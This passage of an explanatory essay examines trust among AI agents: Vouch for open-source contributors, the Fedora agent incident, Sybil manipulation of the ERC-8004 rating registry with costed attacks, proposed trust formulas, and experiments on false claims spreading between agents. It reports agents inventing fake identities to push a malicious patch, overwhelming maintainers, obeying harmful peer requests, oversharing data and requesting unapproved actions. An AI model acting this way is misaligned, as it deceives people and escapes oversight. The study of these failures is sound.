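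A more determined agent might invent its own supporters. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes an agent that did this in July 2026, using several made-up identities to press for its malicious pull request, which a human maintainer refused.

### An old account at Fedora

Fedora, a version of the Linux operating system, had the opposite problem in May 2026, when the suspicious account belonged to someone who had been active in the project since at least 2016. *AI agent runs amok in Fedora and elsewhere* (2026) describes how an apparently unsupervised agent used the account to reassign bug reports and close some of them with useless explanations. A related GitHub account submitted a patch for Anaconda, Fedora's installer, but the patch seemed unrelated to the bug it was meant to fix. Adam Williamson, who investigated, wrote that the agent answered objections with AI-written arguments that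 "eventually overwhelmed the maintainer into merging the fix".

The account's owner replied that someone had stolen his credentials. Williamson wasn't sure what to believe, partly because the emails didn't read like the owner's earlier ones. Someone might have stolen the account and since lost control of it, the owner might have been running the agent all along, or a thief might have been writing the emails. In all three cases, a vouch from 2016 would have been an honest judgement about a real person, but it wouldn't have shown who was using the account in 2026. Entries in Vouch's file don't expire, so the old vouch would still have counted.

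Vouch might have helped with the Anaconda patch, since the patch came from a separate GitHub account that would have needed its own vouch. But one of Anaconda's developers said the account had at first looked like an eager newcomer, and that its replies were a bit odd but plausible. An agent that could keep up that impression through several rounds of code review could probably write a convincing introduction.

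He also thought the early stages of an attack like the one on XZ could look very similar, though nobody found anything clearly malicious. The suspicious activity began on 7 April and lasted about seven weeks, until Williamson raised the alarm on 27 May. Most of it took place in the last two weeks.

### Who answers for a newcomer

The best argument for vouching is that it makes a person responsible. When the web browser project Ladybird stopped taking public pull requests in June 2026, its founder, Kling (2026), wrote, "Whether code was typed by hand is beside the point." He wanted changes to the browser to come from people who will answer for the consequences.

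Vouch supports this only in part, because nothing happens automatically to a maintainer who vouches for the wrong person. The connection is easier to see on Lobsters, a discussion site for programmers, where new members need an invitation from an existing one and the site publishes a tree of who invited whom. If several troublesome accounts turn up on one branch, moderators can trace them to the member who let them in. The tree is also a better defence against Sybils than a plain list of names, because it shows when one person has invited forty fake accounts.

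An invitation or vouch can still cover very little. arXiv, the website where scientists share papers before peer review, requires many first-time authors to get an endorsement from an established author in their field. The endorsement is mostly a judgement that the newcomer belongs in the field, and the endorser isn't expected to check that the paper is correct. Taking an endorsement as support for the paper's results is the same mistake as treating a vouch as a code review.

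Vouching can also save maintainers time. Suppose 100 strangers each want to contribute a pull request that takes 30 minutes to review. Reviewing them all would take 50 hours. If the maintainers first spend three minutes reading a request from each person and approve 20, the total falls to 15 hours, with five spent on requests and ten on reviews. The saving depends on how well maintainers can judge people from their requests. If AI makes nearly all the requests sound good and the maintainers approve 80, the total rises to 45 hours. Agents could also send far more than 100 requests, since a paragraph takes even less effort to produce than a patch.

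### The objections

Some people feared that the system would shut newcomers out of Ghostty. Hashimoto answered that getting a vouch should be simple, and that introducing yourself or discussing a proposal is enough to start with, according to *Ghostty Creator Introduces "Vouch" A Reputation System to Combat Low-Quality AI Contributions* (2026).

This is reassuring for newcomers, but it also makes the vouch weak evidence. If a short introduction is enough, Kai Gritun's email would have been a good first attempt at getting one. Ghostty's ban on AI-written requests helps only if its maintainers can recognise them. Asking for more, such as a video call or a recommendation from someone they know, would keep out more agents, but also shy people, people who write poor English and anyone without contacts in the project. I think Hashimoto is right to ask for little, since a project can withdraw a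 vouch and still reviews each change. Asking for little makes much less sense when dozens of other projects accept the vouch automatically.

The other difficulty is that Vouch checks who submits a pull request, not its contents. If Ruth were a vouched contributor, the software would let through a patch that her assistant had written and she had never read. The maintainers could denounce her, but only after someone had spent time on the patch.

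A dispute at Node.js, a widely used system for running JavaScript, shows the limits of personal trust. In January 2026 Matteo Collina, a member of the committee that directs the project, submitted a change of about 19,000 lines. He disclosed that he had written it with a lot of help from Claude and said he had reviewed all of it. Although Collina had stronger credentials than any newcomer could have, another prominent developer, Fedor Indutny, started a petition to ban AI-generated pull requests. Critics questioned whether anyone could properly review so much code, and whether the change met the project's rules on certifying where contributions come from.

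### How Vouch fared

Vouch's repository had 3,024 stars on 16 February, eleven days after Hashimoto created it, according to Ecosyste.ms. Stars show interest rather than use, and rosslazer remarked at about the same time that very few projects had adopted Vouch. Later that month, Hashimoto wrote that more projects were using it successfully, and Shigeoka reported in June that adoption was still growing. Neither gave figures or compared the quality of contributions before and after a project adopted Vouch, so it's hard to say how well it works.

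Several larger projects chose stricter rules. OpenAI had already made contributions to its coding tool Codex invitation-only in January. Outsiders responded by posting their ideas as suggestions, sometimes with working code attached. On 13 February, six days after Vouch came out, GitHub added a setting that lets only collaborators open pull requests, which gave projects a simpler way to shut strangers out.

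Ladybird went furthest, although it had had more than 1,200 contributors. Kling gave two reasons that bear on vouching. The effort behind a large patch used to be reasonable evidence of good faith but no longer was, and some attackers ran patient, well-funded campaigns to earn maintainers' trust and then abuse it. A vouch can partly replace that evidence, but an attacker willing to spend two years earning trust would probably get one.

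## ERC-8004: a public registry where AI agents are rated

An AI agent that hires other agents, say to fetch weather data or check a contract, may have to choose among strangers within seconds, whereas maintainers who use Vouch have time to read a newcomer's introduction. *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposed a standard for this situation. The standard puts agents' identities and ratings on a blockchain, a public ledger copied across many computers, so no company can quietly delete a bad review. It went live on the Ethereum blockchain on 29 January 2026.

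### The three registries

The identity registry gives each agent a number and a link to a file describing what the agent does and how to reach it. The number is a token that its owner can transfer.

The reputation registry stores ratings. Each consists of a number, optional labels such as "quality" or "speed", and an optional link to supporting evidence.

The validation registry records checks on particular jobs. For example, a validator might repeat an agent's calculation and record a result from 0 to 100. In a later text of the standard, Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, the agent's owner or operator requests the check and names the validator, so a reader still has to decide whether to trust that validator. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) found no validation registry in use on the main networks, so for now anyone choosing an agent has to rely on the ratings.

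In both of those texts, an agent had to authorise a client before the client could rate it. The contracts now in use dropped this rule. According to Quicknode's *ERC-8004 Reputation Registry* (2026), anyone with an Ethereum wallet can now rate an agent, except its owner and approved operators. The old rule let an agent turn away unhappy clients and authorise its own Sybils, but it stopped strangers from attacking a rival's score. Now unhappy clients can rate the agent, but so can rivals posing as them. The ban on owners applies to wallets rather than people, so an owner can easily get round it by opening a second wallet, sending it a few cents for fees, and rating the agent from there.

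### What the registries contained in May 2026

Xiong and colleagues first published their study in June 2026. They collected every registration and rating on three blockchains, Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain (BSC) and Base, from the launch until 13 May.

| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
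| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Ratings with no evidence of an interaction | 98.7% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Rated agents with no ratings left without the flagged ones | 247 (15.8%) | 3,356 (77.9%) | 24,822 (86.8%) |

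Most registrations are placeholders. These aren't necessarily dishonest, since people may reserve an identity before they build anything. The share of agents with a working service could be even lower than the table suggests, because Xiong and colleagues count any agent whose file lists a service, even though their summary describes these services as "live".

"No evidence" means that a rating came with neither a proof of payment nor a reference to a task. Both are optional, so a real customer might leave them out. Xiong and colleagues also checked whether the reviewers on Base had ever made the kind of payment that agents there usually take, a signed transfer of the digital dollar USDC. Only 6.2% had, even counting payments to any recipient, and they wrote 5.1% of the ratings. The test misses free services and other ways of paying, but those would have to be very common to explain the other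 95% of ratings.

The ratings also have no common scale. Reviewers have used the same field for marks out of five, marks out of 100, yes-or-no answers and revenue in dollars. Among 19 Ethereum ratings labelled "review", the median was 4 but a quarter were 86 or higher, presumably because some reviewers were marking out of five and others out of 100. An average of such ratings has no clear meaning. For 159 agents with ratings on both BSC and Base, Xiong and colleagues found no significant correlation between scores on the two chains.

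### What a good score costs

The simplest score is an average, and a single rating can shift it by almost any amount because the contract accepts almost any number. The agent with the most ratings had 1,552, averaging 99.9. One more rating of about −155,000 would bring its average to zero.

A scoring service can prevent this by ignoring values outside 0 to 100. An attacker then needs several top ratings to raise an average, and Xiong and colleagues calculate how many:

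k = ⌈n(τ − m) / (v_max − τ)⌉

Here n is the number of ratings the agent already has, m is their average, τ is the score the attacker wants, and v_max is the highest rating allowed. The brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. After k more ratings of v_max, the average is (nm + k × v_max) / (n + k), and the formula gives the smallest k that brings it to at least τ.

If an agent has 20 ratings that average 80 and its owner wants to raise the average to 90, the formula gives 20 × 10 / 10 = 20 further ratings of 100. These would cost about five cents at Base's median fee of $0.0027 per rating, or $1.10 at Ethereum's median fee of $0.055. Raising the average from 80 to 95 would take 60 ratings of 100, or about 16 cents on Base.

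Inflating an agent's average costs more when it has many honest ratings, but not much more. Raising an average of 80 across 1,000 ratings to 90 would take 1,000 fake ratings, which would cost $2.70. Most agents have only a few ratings, and the median agent needs just one top rating to reach 90.

Xiong and colleagues recommend using the median or a trimmed average, so that a few extreme ratings can't dominate. But an attacker can still control the median by outnumbering the honest reviewers. Against 20 honest ratings, that takes 21 fake ones, which cost about six cents in total. The change therefore helps little unless each rating costs more or each reviewer has limited influence, and the researchers recommend both of those measures too.

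The sums at stake are also small. Among agents on Base with payments that Xiong and colleagues could trace, the median agent had received $0.70 in total, though that is still 259 times the cost of one rating.

### Does a shared funder mean a single owner?

A new wallet needs a little of the blockchain's own currency before it can pay a fee, and the ledger shows who sent that currency. Xiong and colleagues found the account that first funded each reviewer and flagged reviewers who shared a source, even when their wallets were on different blockchains. They ignored money from smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain.

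The risk is that strangers can share a funder. Two people who buy currency from the same exchange may receive it from the same account, and Xiong and colleagues don't mention excluding exchanges. A platform that gives new users a little money for fees would also link them all. The study also reports a misleading common source in the identity registry, where an account associated with a platform called Nookplot received 6,975 new agents and passed 6,909 of them on to different addresses.

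On Base, 770 ratings came with a proof of payment, and all but 57 were from reviewers flagged as Sybils. Xiong and colleagues found the payment itself on the blockchain for 669 of the 770, so at least 612 of the flagged ratings cite a real payment. The attackers may have paid their own agents, or copied the details of other people's payments, since the registry doesn't check proofs of payment. But nearly all the money went through one marketplace, and some of the flagged reviewers may have been ordinary customers whose wallets that marketplace had funded.

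Other groups are much harder to explain innocently. On BSC, 20 wallets with the same funder wrote 21,863 ratings, about 74% of all ratings on that blockchain. Nearly three quarters of these gave a score of exactly 70. On Base, one operator funded 80 wallets that each gave a score of 100 to ten agents, and 79 of those wallets then did nothing more.

That operator sent the money through a smart contract, which the main test doesn't cover, so the method also misses some Sybils. Excluding exchanges would make it miss more, because an attacker could then withdraw the money for every wallet from an exchange.

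There is therefore good evidence that automated groups wrote most of the ratings on BSC. The 90.6% for Base is better understood as the share of reviewers who might be Sybils. Many of them may be innocent, but a reader has no easy way to tell which.

Not all the flagged ratings were favorable. Among agents rated by both flagged and unflagged reviewers, removing the flagged ratings lowered the median agent's score by 11 points on Ethereum but raised it by 9 points on BSC. Some of this activity looks like bulk rating by software that wasn't promoting any particular agent, and the study doesn't establish why anyone did it.

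### The designers left filtering and scoring to others

The designers never presented the plain average of ratings as trustworthy. ERC-8004 warns that Sybils can inflate reputations and says the standard's contribution is to "make signals public and use the same schema". The designers expect others to build scoring systems on top of it, for example by rating the reviewers. The current contract averages ratings only from reviewers the reader lists.

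This is a reasonable division of labour. Cheng and Friedman's theorem implies that a sybilproof score needs a starting point, and a reader who chooses her own reviewers has one, much as Alice does in GnuPG. Public records also let outsiders discover who had funded the reviewers, which they could rarely do on a commercial review site. But the ratings lack a common scale, which undermines the "same schema", and later layers can't recover evidence that nobody recorded. If a reader ignores every flagged reviewer on Base, 24,822 agents have no ratings left.

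Some services already filter the data. Quicknode's explorer, for example, uses only ratings between 0 and 100 with suitable labels, and gives less weight to wallets with little history. This stops the simplest attacks, but an attacker can create wallets early and let them age.

Passing trust from one agent to the next would also require agents to rate each other, and they rarely do. OB-David studied the Ethereum registry up to 9 June 2026 in *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?* and found that about 95% of agents had never received a rating. Most ratings came from ordinary wallets, not registered agents. Agents can use ordinary wallets too, so these ratings may not have come from people. But most reviewers still have no ratings of their own, and a chain of trust can't pass through an unrated reviewer.

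Ethereum's *ERC-8107* proposes a separate registry in which agents sign endorsements of one another, or refuse to rely on one another. An agent's refusal overrides other agents' endorsements only in its own decisions. One agent therefore couldn't block another everywhere, the way a maintainer could block a contributor if projects shared their Vouch denouncements.

### Proposed trust formulas

Three proposals from 2026 show how a later layer might calculate trust between agents. None is specific to ERC-8004, and they use different kinds of evidence.

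*TrustFlow* (Seliuchenko, 2026) adapts PageRank so that an agent's reputation depends on the subject. Each agent gets a list of numbers representing its strengths instead of a single score, and an interaction about medicine passes on mainly medical reputation. This fits Jøsang's point that people trust each other for particular purposes.

Seliuchenko tested the method on 50 agents in eight fields. Ten searches each returned five agents, and 78% of the results were in the right field. The worst of four attacks reduced this to 74%, a difference of two results out of 50. However, a result counted as correct if the agent worked in the right field, even if it was malicious, and one attack raised the figure to 80%. More relevantly, the malicious agents ranked in the bottom 30%, but no attack used more than five of them.

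A larger attack might do better. TrustFlow gives every agent some starting reputation, based partly on the content it has published, and Seliuchenko's upper limit for a group of Sybils depends on the sum of their starting reputations. Each Sybil with plausible content, which a language model can write, therefore raises the limit. TrustFlow also gives less weight to links between agents with the same owner, but only if it can detect the common owner from shared keys, wallets or registration details.

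**TrustChain.** Iftode (2026), in *Trust Computation for the TrustChain Bilateral Ledger Protocol*, uses records of dealings instead of ratings. The document is an Internet-Draft, a proposal that anyone can submit to the body that sets internet standards. When two agents deal with each other, both sign a record of it. The score is then

trust = connectivity × integrity × diversity

Connectivity measures how well a set of seeds connects to the agent, using either max-flow or MeritRank. Integrity is the fraction of the agent's records that are in order and correctly signed. Diversity is the number of partners the agent has dealt with, divided by five and capped at 1. An agent that the seeds can't reach scores zero, even if all its records are in order and correctly signed.

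Requiring a path from a seed is sound, but the links are weak evidence. Two signatures show that an interaction took place, but they don't show whether it went well. If an attacker's agent buys something from a trusted agent, the seller's signed record adds a link from the seller to the attacker. In the recommended setup, software running beside each agent handles these records without involving the agent. An attacker could therefore gain attack edges by buying from trusted agents.

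An attacker can easily raise the diversity factor, because the partners don't have to be trusted themselves. If he has one real partner, his diversity is 0.2. Adding four Sybils as partners raises it to 1 and can make his score up to five times as high.

The connectivity formula also seems to contain a mistake. Iftode says three independent paths should earn full credit, and divides the path score by three. But both algorithms produce a path score of at most 1, so connectivity can't exceed one third. As written, no agent except a seed can score above 0.33.

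**NostrAgent.** Larsen and Moghaddam (2026), in *NostrAgent*, let agents sign vouches for one another's abilities, each with a confidence between 0 and 1. A reader's program starts from agents she already trusts and looks for paths of vouches that lead to a stranger. It combines them with this rule:

trust = 1 − ∏(1 − d^|p| × ∏w)

For each path p, the program multiplies together the confidence values w along the path, then multiplies the result by d^|p|, where |p| is the number of links and d is normally 0.5. Longer paths therefore count for less. The outer product combines the paths as if each were independent evidence.

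Suppose a reader trusts M at 0.9, and M vouches for a target at 1. This path has two links, so the target scores 0.5² × 0.9 = 0.225.

Now suppose M creates ten Sybils, vouches for each at 1, and has each vouch for the target at 1. This creates ten paths of three links, each worth 0.5³ × 0.9 = 0.1125 on its own. Together they give 1 − (1 − 0.1125)¹⁰, or about 0.70. M has tripled the target's score, but this adds no evidence, because every path still depends on M.

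Larsen and Moghaddam acknowledge that paths with a link in common make the score too high. They calculate that the error for two such paths, each with two links, is at most 1/16, or about 0.06. This is correct for a pair, but the error grows as more paths share the link. If we count the reader's link to M only once, the ten Sybils give

0.5 × 0.9 × (1 − 0.75¹⁰) ≈ 0.42

so the original rule overestimates the score by about 0.27.

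| How M supports the target | Score under NostrAgent's rule | Score if the link to M counts once | Cost of the identities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct vouch | 0.23 | 0.23 | – |
| 5 Sybils | 0.45 | 0.34 | 5,000 satoshis |
| 10 Sybils | 0.70 | 0.42 | 10,000 satoshis |
| 20 Sybils | 0.91 | 0.45 | 20,000 satoshis |

The corrected score can never exceed 0.45, the value of the link to M. Ten Sybils still nearly double it, because the calculation treats their vouches as independent. Under max-flow trust, the Sybils would not raise the score.

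The costs in the table use Larsen and Moghaddam's price of 1,000 satoshis per identity. A satoshi is a hundred-millionth of a bitcoin, so if a bitcoin is worth $100,000, ten Sybils cost $10. Larsen and Moghaddam's own tests show a similar pattern, with five fake identities reaching a score of 0.48 for 5,000 satoshis and 20 reaching 0.998. They accept that the price only deters Sybils and doesn't formally prevent them.

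Even $10 may be too high. An agent incurs the charge when it pays for a service, and the trust calculation doesn't check whether an identity has ever paid for anything, so a Sybil that only signs vouches might cost nothing. A reader could block this attack by ignoring paths of more than two links, but she would also miss honest agents further away.

### What counts as one agent?

All these rules score each identity, and agents can have as many identities as their owners like. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, researchers traced over 1.5 million agents to the people they acted for, about 17,000 in total. Each person had about 88 agents on average, so one person could be behind dozens of approving replies to a post.

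ERC-8004 has the same problem. Xiong and colleagues found that 49,187 agents, almost all on BSC, shared the description "AI-driven multi-chain trading agent with on-chain reputation". We can't tell from the description whether they are one operator's copies or a popular product with thousands of customers.

Defining an agent by its registry number is the simplest option, but it works poorly. Somebody can buy a well-rated agent's token and keep its ratings while replacing everything behind it. An owner with bad ratings can register the same program under a new number. *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)*, a proposal to link an agent's registrations across blockchains, would keep a penalty in force even if the owner unlinks a registration and later relinks it. The owner could still start again with an unconnected identity.

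Xiong and colleagues recommend limiting influence per principal instead of per address, which makes sense for counting votes. Iftode's draft similarly divides a principal's score equally among the agents that openly act for that principal. If a principal with a score of 0.3 appoints ten agents, each scores 0.03, so appointing more agents doesn't raise the total. But the draft seems to count only the agents the principal appoints directly. If one of them appointed a hundred helpers, each helper could apparently score as much as that agent.

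An owner can also avoid the division by giving each copy a new key and not declaring the connection. Personhood credentials could make that harder, but companies run agents too, and one person may have good reasons to run several.

An agent's reliability is often better judged by its combination of model, instructions and tools than by its principal. One person's weather agent may be excellent and her legal agent useless, while two strangers' agents may make the same mistakes if they use the same combination. A rating is most informative about that combination, and becomes less informative when the owner changes any part of it. ERC-8004 lets owners make such changes and keep their ratings.

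Suppose forty agents reply to the post about carbon monoxide alarms and confirm that the alarms fail after a year. Each agent has its own registry number, but the forty have only eight owners, and each runs on one of two models. If each owner had one vote, the agents would have eight votes. As a check on whether the post really says that the alarms fail, their replies are worth little more than two readings, one by each model. The replies add no evidence that the alarms fail, because none of the agents has any information except the original post.

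## Experiments on content passed from one trusted agent to another

Even if a registry could guarantee that every agent in it was genuine and that nobody ran Sybils, a false claim could still spread through it. One genuine agent can repeat another's mistake, just as people can repeat their friends' mistakes.

### Five friends and one post

Four friends besides Ruth also send Alice the post about carbon monoxide alarms, each as a summary by their own AI assistant. Alice has known all five for years, and nobody has broken into their accounts. The summaries are worded differently, but all contain the claim that the alarm stops working after a year.

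Alice initially thinks there is a 20% chance that the model has such a fault, or odds of 1:4. Suppose posts of this kind are right 75% of the time, whether or not the fault is real. A post that reports the fault is then three times as likely if the fault exists (75%) as if it doesn't (25%), so reading one should triple her odds.

| What Alice has received | Odds | Her confidence |
|---|---|---|
| One summary | 3:4 | 43% |
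| Five summaries, treated as independent | 243:4 | 98% |
| Five summaries, treated as one evidence root | 3:4 | 43% |
| Five summaries, and one friend's own alarm failed | 9:4 | 69% |

The third row is right, because all five summaries depend on the same post. At 43% Alice should still test her alarm, since a test takes little effort, but she doesn't have good enough grounds to tell the neighbours that theirs are faulty. The last row assumes that a friend's first-hand experience is also worth a factor of three, which is more than the four extra summaries add.

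Those extra summaries do help a little, because they let Alice check what the post claimed. Suppose each assistant has a 10% chance of reporting the opposite. A single summary then multiplies her odds by only 2.3, which leaves her at 37%. Five summaries that agree make it almost certain that she has the post's claim right and bring her back to 43%, which is the highest she can get from any number of summaries.

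A friend's decision to forward something is evidence only if the friend is selective, as with accepting friend requests. If Dana passes on only what she has looked into, trust in her message rests partly on her own checking as well as on the original source.

*Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) points out that the two-source rule used in newsrooms counts independent sources, not publications. But the rule is hard to apply to a collection of texts. When the paper tested text-similarity software, independent reports of an event scored nearly as similar to the original report as rewrites of that report did.

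Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, prove more generally that if the same texts could have come from one source or from several, no program can always tell which from the texts alone. They also point out that a root belongs to a particular claim, so two articles may share one measurement of how long the alarm lasts and still have separate evidence about its price.

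### What summaries lose on the way

So far, the only mistake an assistant could make was to reverse the claim. Smaller changes are probably more common. An assistant might drop the words "in damp rooms" or turn "may stop working" into "stops working".

*From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) measured this kind of change by having models paraphrase a text, then repeatedly paraphrase their own output. On medical texts, one Claude 4.5 model's measure of overstated certainty rose from 20% after one rewrite to 40% after five. Understatement stayed flat, and below 15% for four of the five models, so it didn't cancel out the overstatement. On another set of texts, most of the distortion appeared in the first rewrite, so a single assistant between Alice and the post may be enough to cause it.

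People do much the same. *Lost Before Translation* (2026) lists decades of findings that human retelling simplifies a story, reduces the doubt it expresses and separates claims from their sources. Accuracy can also collapse quickly in longer chains of AI systems. *Faithful, Not Corrective* (2026) cites work on delegated tasks in which this happened within five stages.

In *Trustworthy LLM-Mediated Communication* (2025), AI software interviews a sender, extracts the content and then answers the recipient's questions, which is close to Ruth's situation. Each hand-over lost or distorted something, and generalities tended to replace specific details. The system also presented explicit statements, reasonable inferences and uncertain claims with equal confidence, so a recipient couldn't tell which parts the sender would have vouched for.

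None of these experiments included a person who reads an AI summary and decides to pass it on, perhaps adding "this is worrying". Such a person might open the original and notice the words about damp rooms, or they might vouch for a sentence that no person wrote.

Agreement between summaries is a poor check on omissions. The 43% figure for five summaries is based on the assumption that the assistants make mistakes independently, but assistants that share a model may all drop the same words. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about agents that share a document collection or a tool.

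### Whether models count reports or roots

Alice might ask her own assistant to weigh the five messages. Whether this helps depends on the model and what it knows about the sources.

*Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) gave models 2,976 true-or-false puzzles. Each puzzle had two sources, and each source produced three reports, each with a 65% chance of being right. A source's three reports were independent in some puzzles, exact copies in others, and partly dependent in the rest. The prompt stated which, so the models' answers could always be compared with an exact one.

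Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol came very close to the right weights. In one partly dependent setting, three agreeing reports were worth 1.70 independent ones, and both models gave them that weight. Claude Haiku 5.5, a cheaper model, gave three exact copies a weight of 2.9 when the right weight was 1. GPT-6 Luna gave three partly dependent reports less weight than a single report deserves.

Telling a model to count each source once isn't a safe remedy. The instruction improved Haiku's answers when the reports were copies, but made them worse when the reports were independent. It also made Opus's and Sol's answers worse there, because they followed the instruction and discarded good evidence.

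These prompts specified exactly how the reports depended on one another. Alice's assistant would seldom have that information, and without it, a model's answer can depend on how the evidence is laid out. Liu and colleagues gave four small open models the same 160 words from one source, either as a single record or divided into four. Dividing the text raised the relative likelihood of the answer it supported by 10 to 33 percentage points. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* reports that most models discount exact repeats, but that finding doesn't cover five assistants paraphrasing the same source.

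### Boots's network of genuine agents

*Networked Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web* (Boots, 2026) followed an unsupported claim through a network of twelve agents that were all doing legitimate work. Three were researchers, three verifiers, three publishers and three coordinators, and all ran on Qwen3-4B, a small open model. They prepared briefs about fictional events (date, location and capacity) or resources (item, location and quantity). If the records didn't support a value, the agents were supposed to leave it blank and say they were uncertain.

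A separate sender agent gave one researcher three misleading reports from a single source, and the researcher wrote an assessment. Verifiers and publishers built on the researchers' work, and the coordinators made the final decisions. The sender did not have to contact most of the agents whose decisions it affected.

Boots scored identity, evidence and permission separately. Software outside the agents kept the true records, the agents' identities and the list of who could approve what, so an agent couldn't change any of these by asserting something. The three can come apart in several ways:

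- An authentic publisher can publish a false claim.
- A claim can be correct although the agent that marked it "verified" had seen no evidence for it.
- A well-supported report can come with a request that its author has no right to make.

Alice's five questions don't include permission because she is only reading, but permission matters once an agent acts on what it reads. A message that the brief "has approval for release" is a claim like any other, and repeating it doesn't create an approval.

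For evidence, Boots counts roots separately from publishers, even if every publisher is real.

The study had 1,080 research units. In some tests a unit was one agent's decision, and in others it was a run of the whole network or a continuation of such a run.

#### More publishers, and public reports

The first test measured whether a claim becomes more convincing when several publishers repeat it. In every case, a coordinator saw three reports of a false claim, the reports' origins, and a verifier's assessment. The coordinator marked the claim as verified in 47 of 60 cases (78.3%) when the reports came from several publishers that relied on one source, and in 45 of 60 (75.0%) when a single publisher had written all three.

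The difference is two cases, which could easily be chance. It doesn't show that agents resist a false claim repeated by several publishers, because the test had little room to show an effect. With one publisher, the coordinator already verified the false claim in 45 of the 60 briefs, including all 30 event briefs. The number could rise only among the 30 resource briefs, where it went from 15 to 17 with more publishers.

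When the claims were true and had independent support, the coordinator decided correctly in all 60 cases. This result alone doesn't show that the coordinator can tell true claims from false ones, because an agent that marks nearly everything as verified would also do well on true claims.

The second test compared 30 pairs of networks, with only one network in each pair letting agents publish reports for others to read. In both groups, 132 of 330 downstream recipients (40.0%) either verified something without support or requested something they had no permission for. But agents in both groups could pass results to each other privately, so the false claim could spread without publishing. Publishing also added a risk that the 40% doesn't measure, because 21 of the 90 public reports contained wrong values that an agent had marked as verified, and any later reader could have picked them up.

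#### Corrections that name the dependent reports

The clearest result comes from testing what happens after someone discovers the error. All twelve agents received the available original records and a notice warning that the source's word didn't prove anything had been verified or approved. One of the two versions of the notice also named the reports that had relied on the source.

| Outcome | Notice about the source only | Notice that also named dependent reports |
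|---|---|---|
| Decisions still invalid | 52 of 360 (14.4%) | 29 of 360 (8.1%) |
| Initially wrong decisions put right | 31 of 83 | 54 of 83 |
| Initially wrong reports repaired | 16 of 63 | 36 of 63 |

Both notices went to the same agents, so the improvement didn't come from warning more of them. Boots acknowledges that the second notice may have worked because it was longer or more relevant, rather than because it traced where the claim came from. Even with the second notice, 27 of the 63 wrong reports stayed wrong.

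The comparison also applies to Alice. If the stranger edits his post to say that the alarms fail only in damp rooms, her messages will still contain five summaries of the old version. Telling Ruth that the post has changed may not be enough if she has forgotten her message came from it. Someone would need a record of which messages depend on which post, and content-tracing tools try to keep one.

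After the correction, agents that started with a blank history did no better than agents that kept their earlier conversations, which made 62 correct decisions out of 120, compared with 57 for the blank-history agents.

Coordinators that had been through the misleading episode still requested an unapproved action in all 90 cases, whatever kind of correction they received. Reminding them what they had permission to do made no difference. A separate program checked each request against the real permissions and blocked it, which is a good reason not to leave that decision to the agents. The result is weaker evidence about the effects of deception, because the agents often failed without being deceived. In 70 trial runs with no misleading material, all met the standard for handling evidence, but only 38 met the combined standard for safe work.

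Qwen3-4B's high error rate limits these findings. Boots tested one small model on two invented tasks and gave the agents one chance to reconsider. We can therefore infer little from the two null results about networks of better agents, which might notice a shared source or might give more weight to a crowd. The repair result is more reliable because both notices started from the same mistakes, but it also needs repeating with larger models. Shao and colleagues' results suggest that a strong model could handle the shared source well if told about it.

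### How far models defer to other agents

An agent in Boots's network could check a claim against records, but agents often can't do this and have to decide how much to believe their peers.

In *Epistemic Context Learning*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) trained small models to answer maths and programming questions after seeing two peers' answers. One peer was always right and the other always wrong, and five earlier rounds showed which was which. The researchers then swapped the peers' roles for a final test. A model that relied on track records would have followed the wrong peer and done much worse. Accuracy fell by at most 11 points and sometimes rose, so the models had mostly ignored the history.

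The models were influenced by their peers' answers. When both peers were wrong, the accuracy of one model, Qwen 2.5-3B, fell from 73% to 5% on maths questions, far below the 65% it scored after training without peers.

Zhou and colleagues' remedy is to show the model only the history at first and have it write down how reliable each peer has been. The model then sees the question and the new answers, together with its own notes. Even before any further training, this raised Qwen 2.5-3B's accuracy on programming questions from 50% to 76%. In effect, the model has to form direct trust in each peer before it sees the new answers. That helps against a peer that is usually wrong, but it wouldn't protect Alice's assistant from Ruth, whose excellent record comes mostly from things she saw herself.

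Deference to another agent can also override a model's caution. In *The Dark Side of LLMs*, Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025) found that models carried out harmful requests from a peer agent that they had refused from a user. All 18 models they tested complied with a peer.

In *Building and Measuring Trust Between Large Language Models*, Buyl, Fettach and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and DeepSeek-V3 and found that they didn't necessarily trust another model more than a user. After a few friendly exchanges, all three were easier to persuade with the same arguments. Asking the models how much they trusted their partner didn't give a useful warning, because their answers to a trust questionnaire had either little correlation or a strongly negative one with how they behaved.

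*The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) examines a different danger, that a trusting agent may disclose too much. The study ran 1,488 interaction chains in which one agent held sensitive information and another asked for help with a task. It set the first agent's trust in the second to 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9. As trust increased from 0.1 to 0.9, the rate at which the first agent disclosed more than the task needed rose from 5% to 41% for a GPT model and from 5% to 71% for Llama-3-8B.

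The direction of this result is unsurprising, because the trust setting controlled how strictly the agent refused and how much detail it gave. The size of the increase and the differences between models are more informative. But the study didn't test whether agents believe false content from a peer they trust, so it doesn't show how readily such content spreads.

### A false statement from an honest agent

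Chugh, Singh and colleagues (2026) studied something closer to that question in *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness*. They had agents arrange meetings between a professor and students, with each agent acting for one principal. The agents refused when a principal asked them to lie, but a dishonest principal could get round this by lying to the agent instead.

In the experiment, the principal falsely told their own agent that the other person's existing commitment had been cancelled. The agent passed this on to the other person's agent as fact. If the attack succeeded, the other person's agent deleted the commitment from its principal's calendar and booked the meeting in its place.

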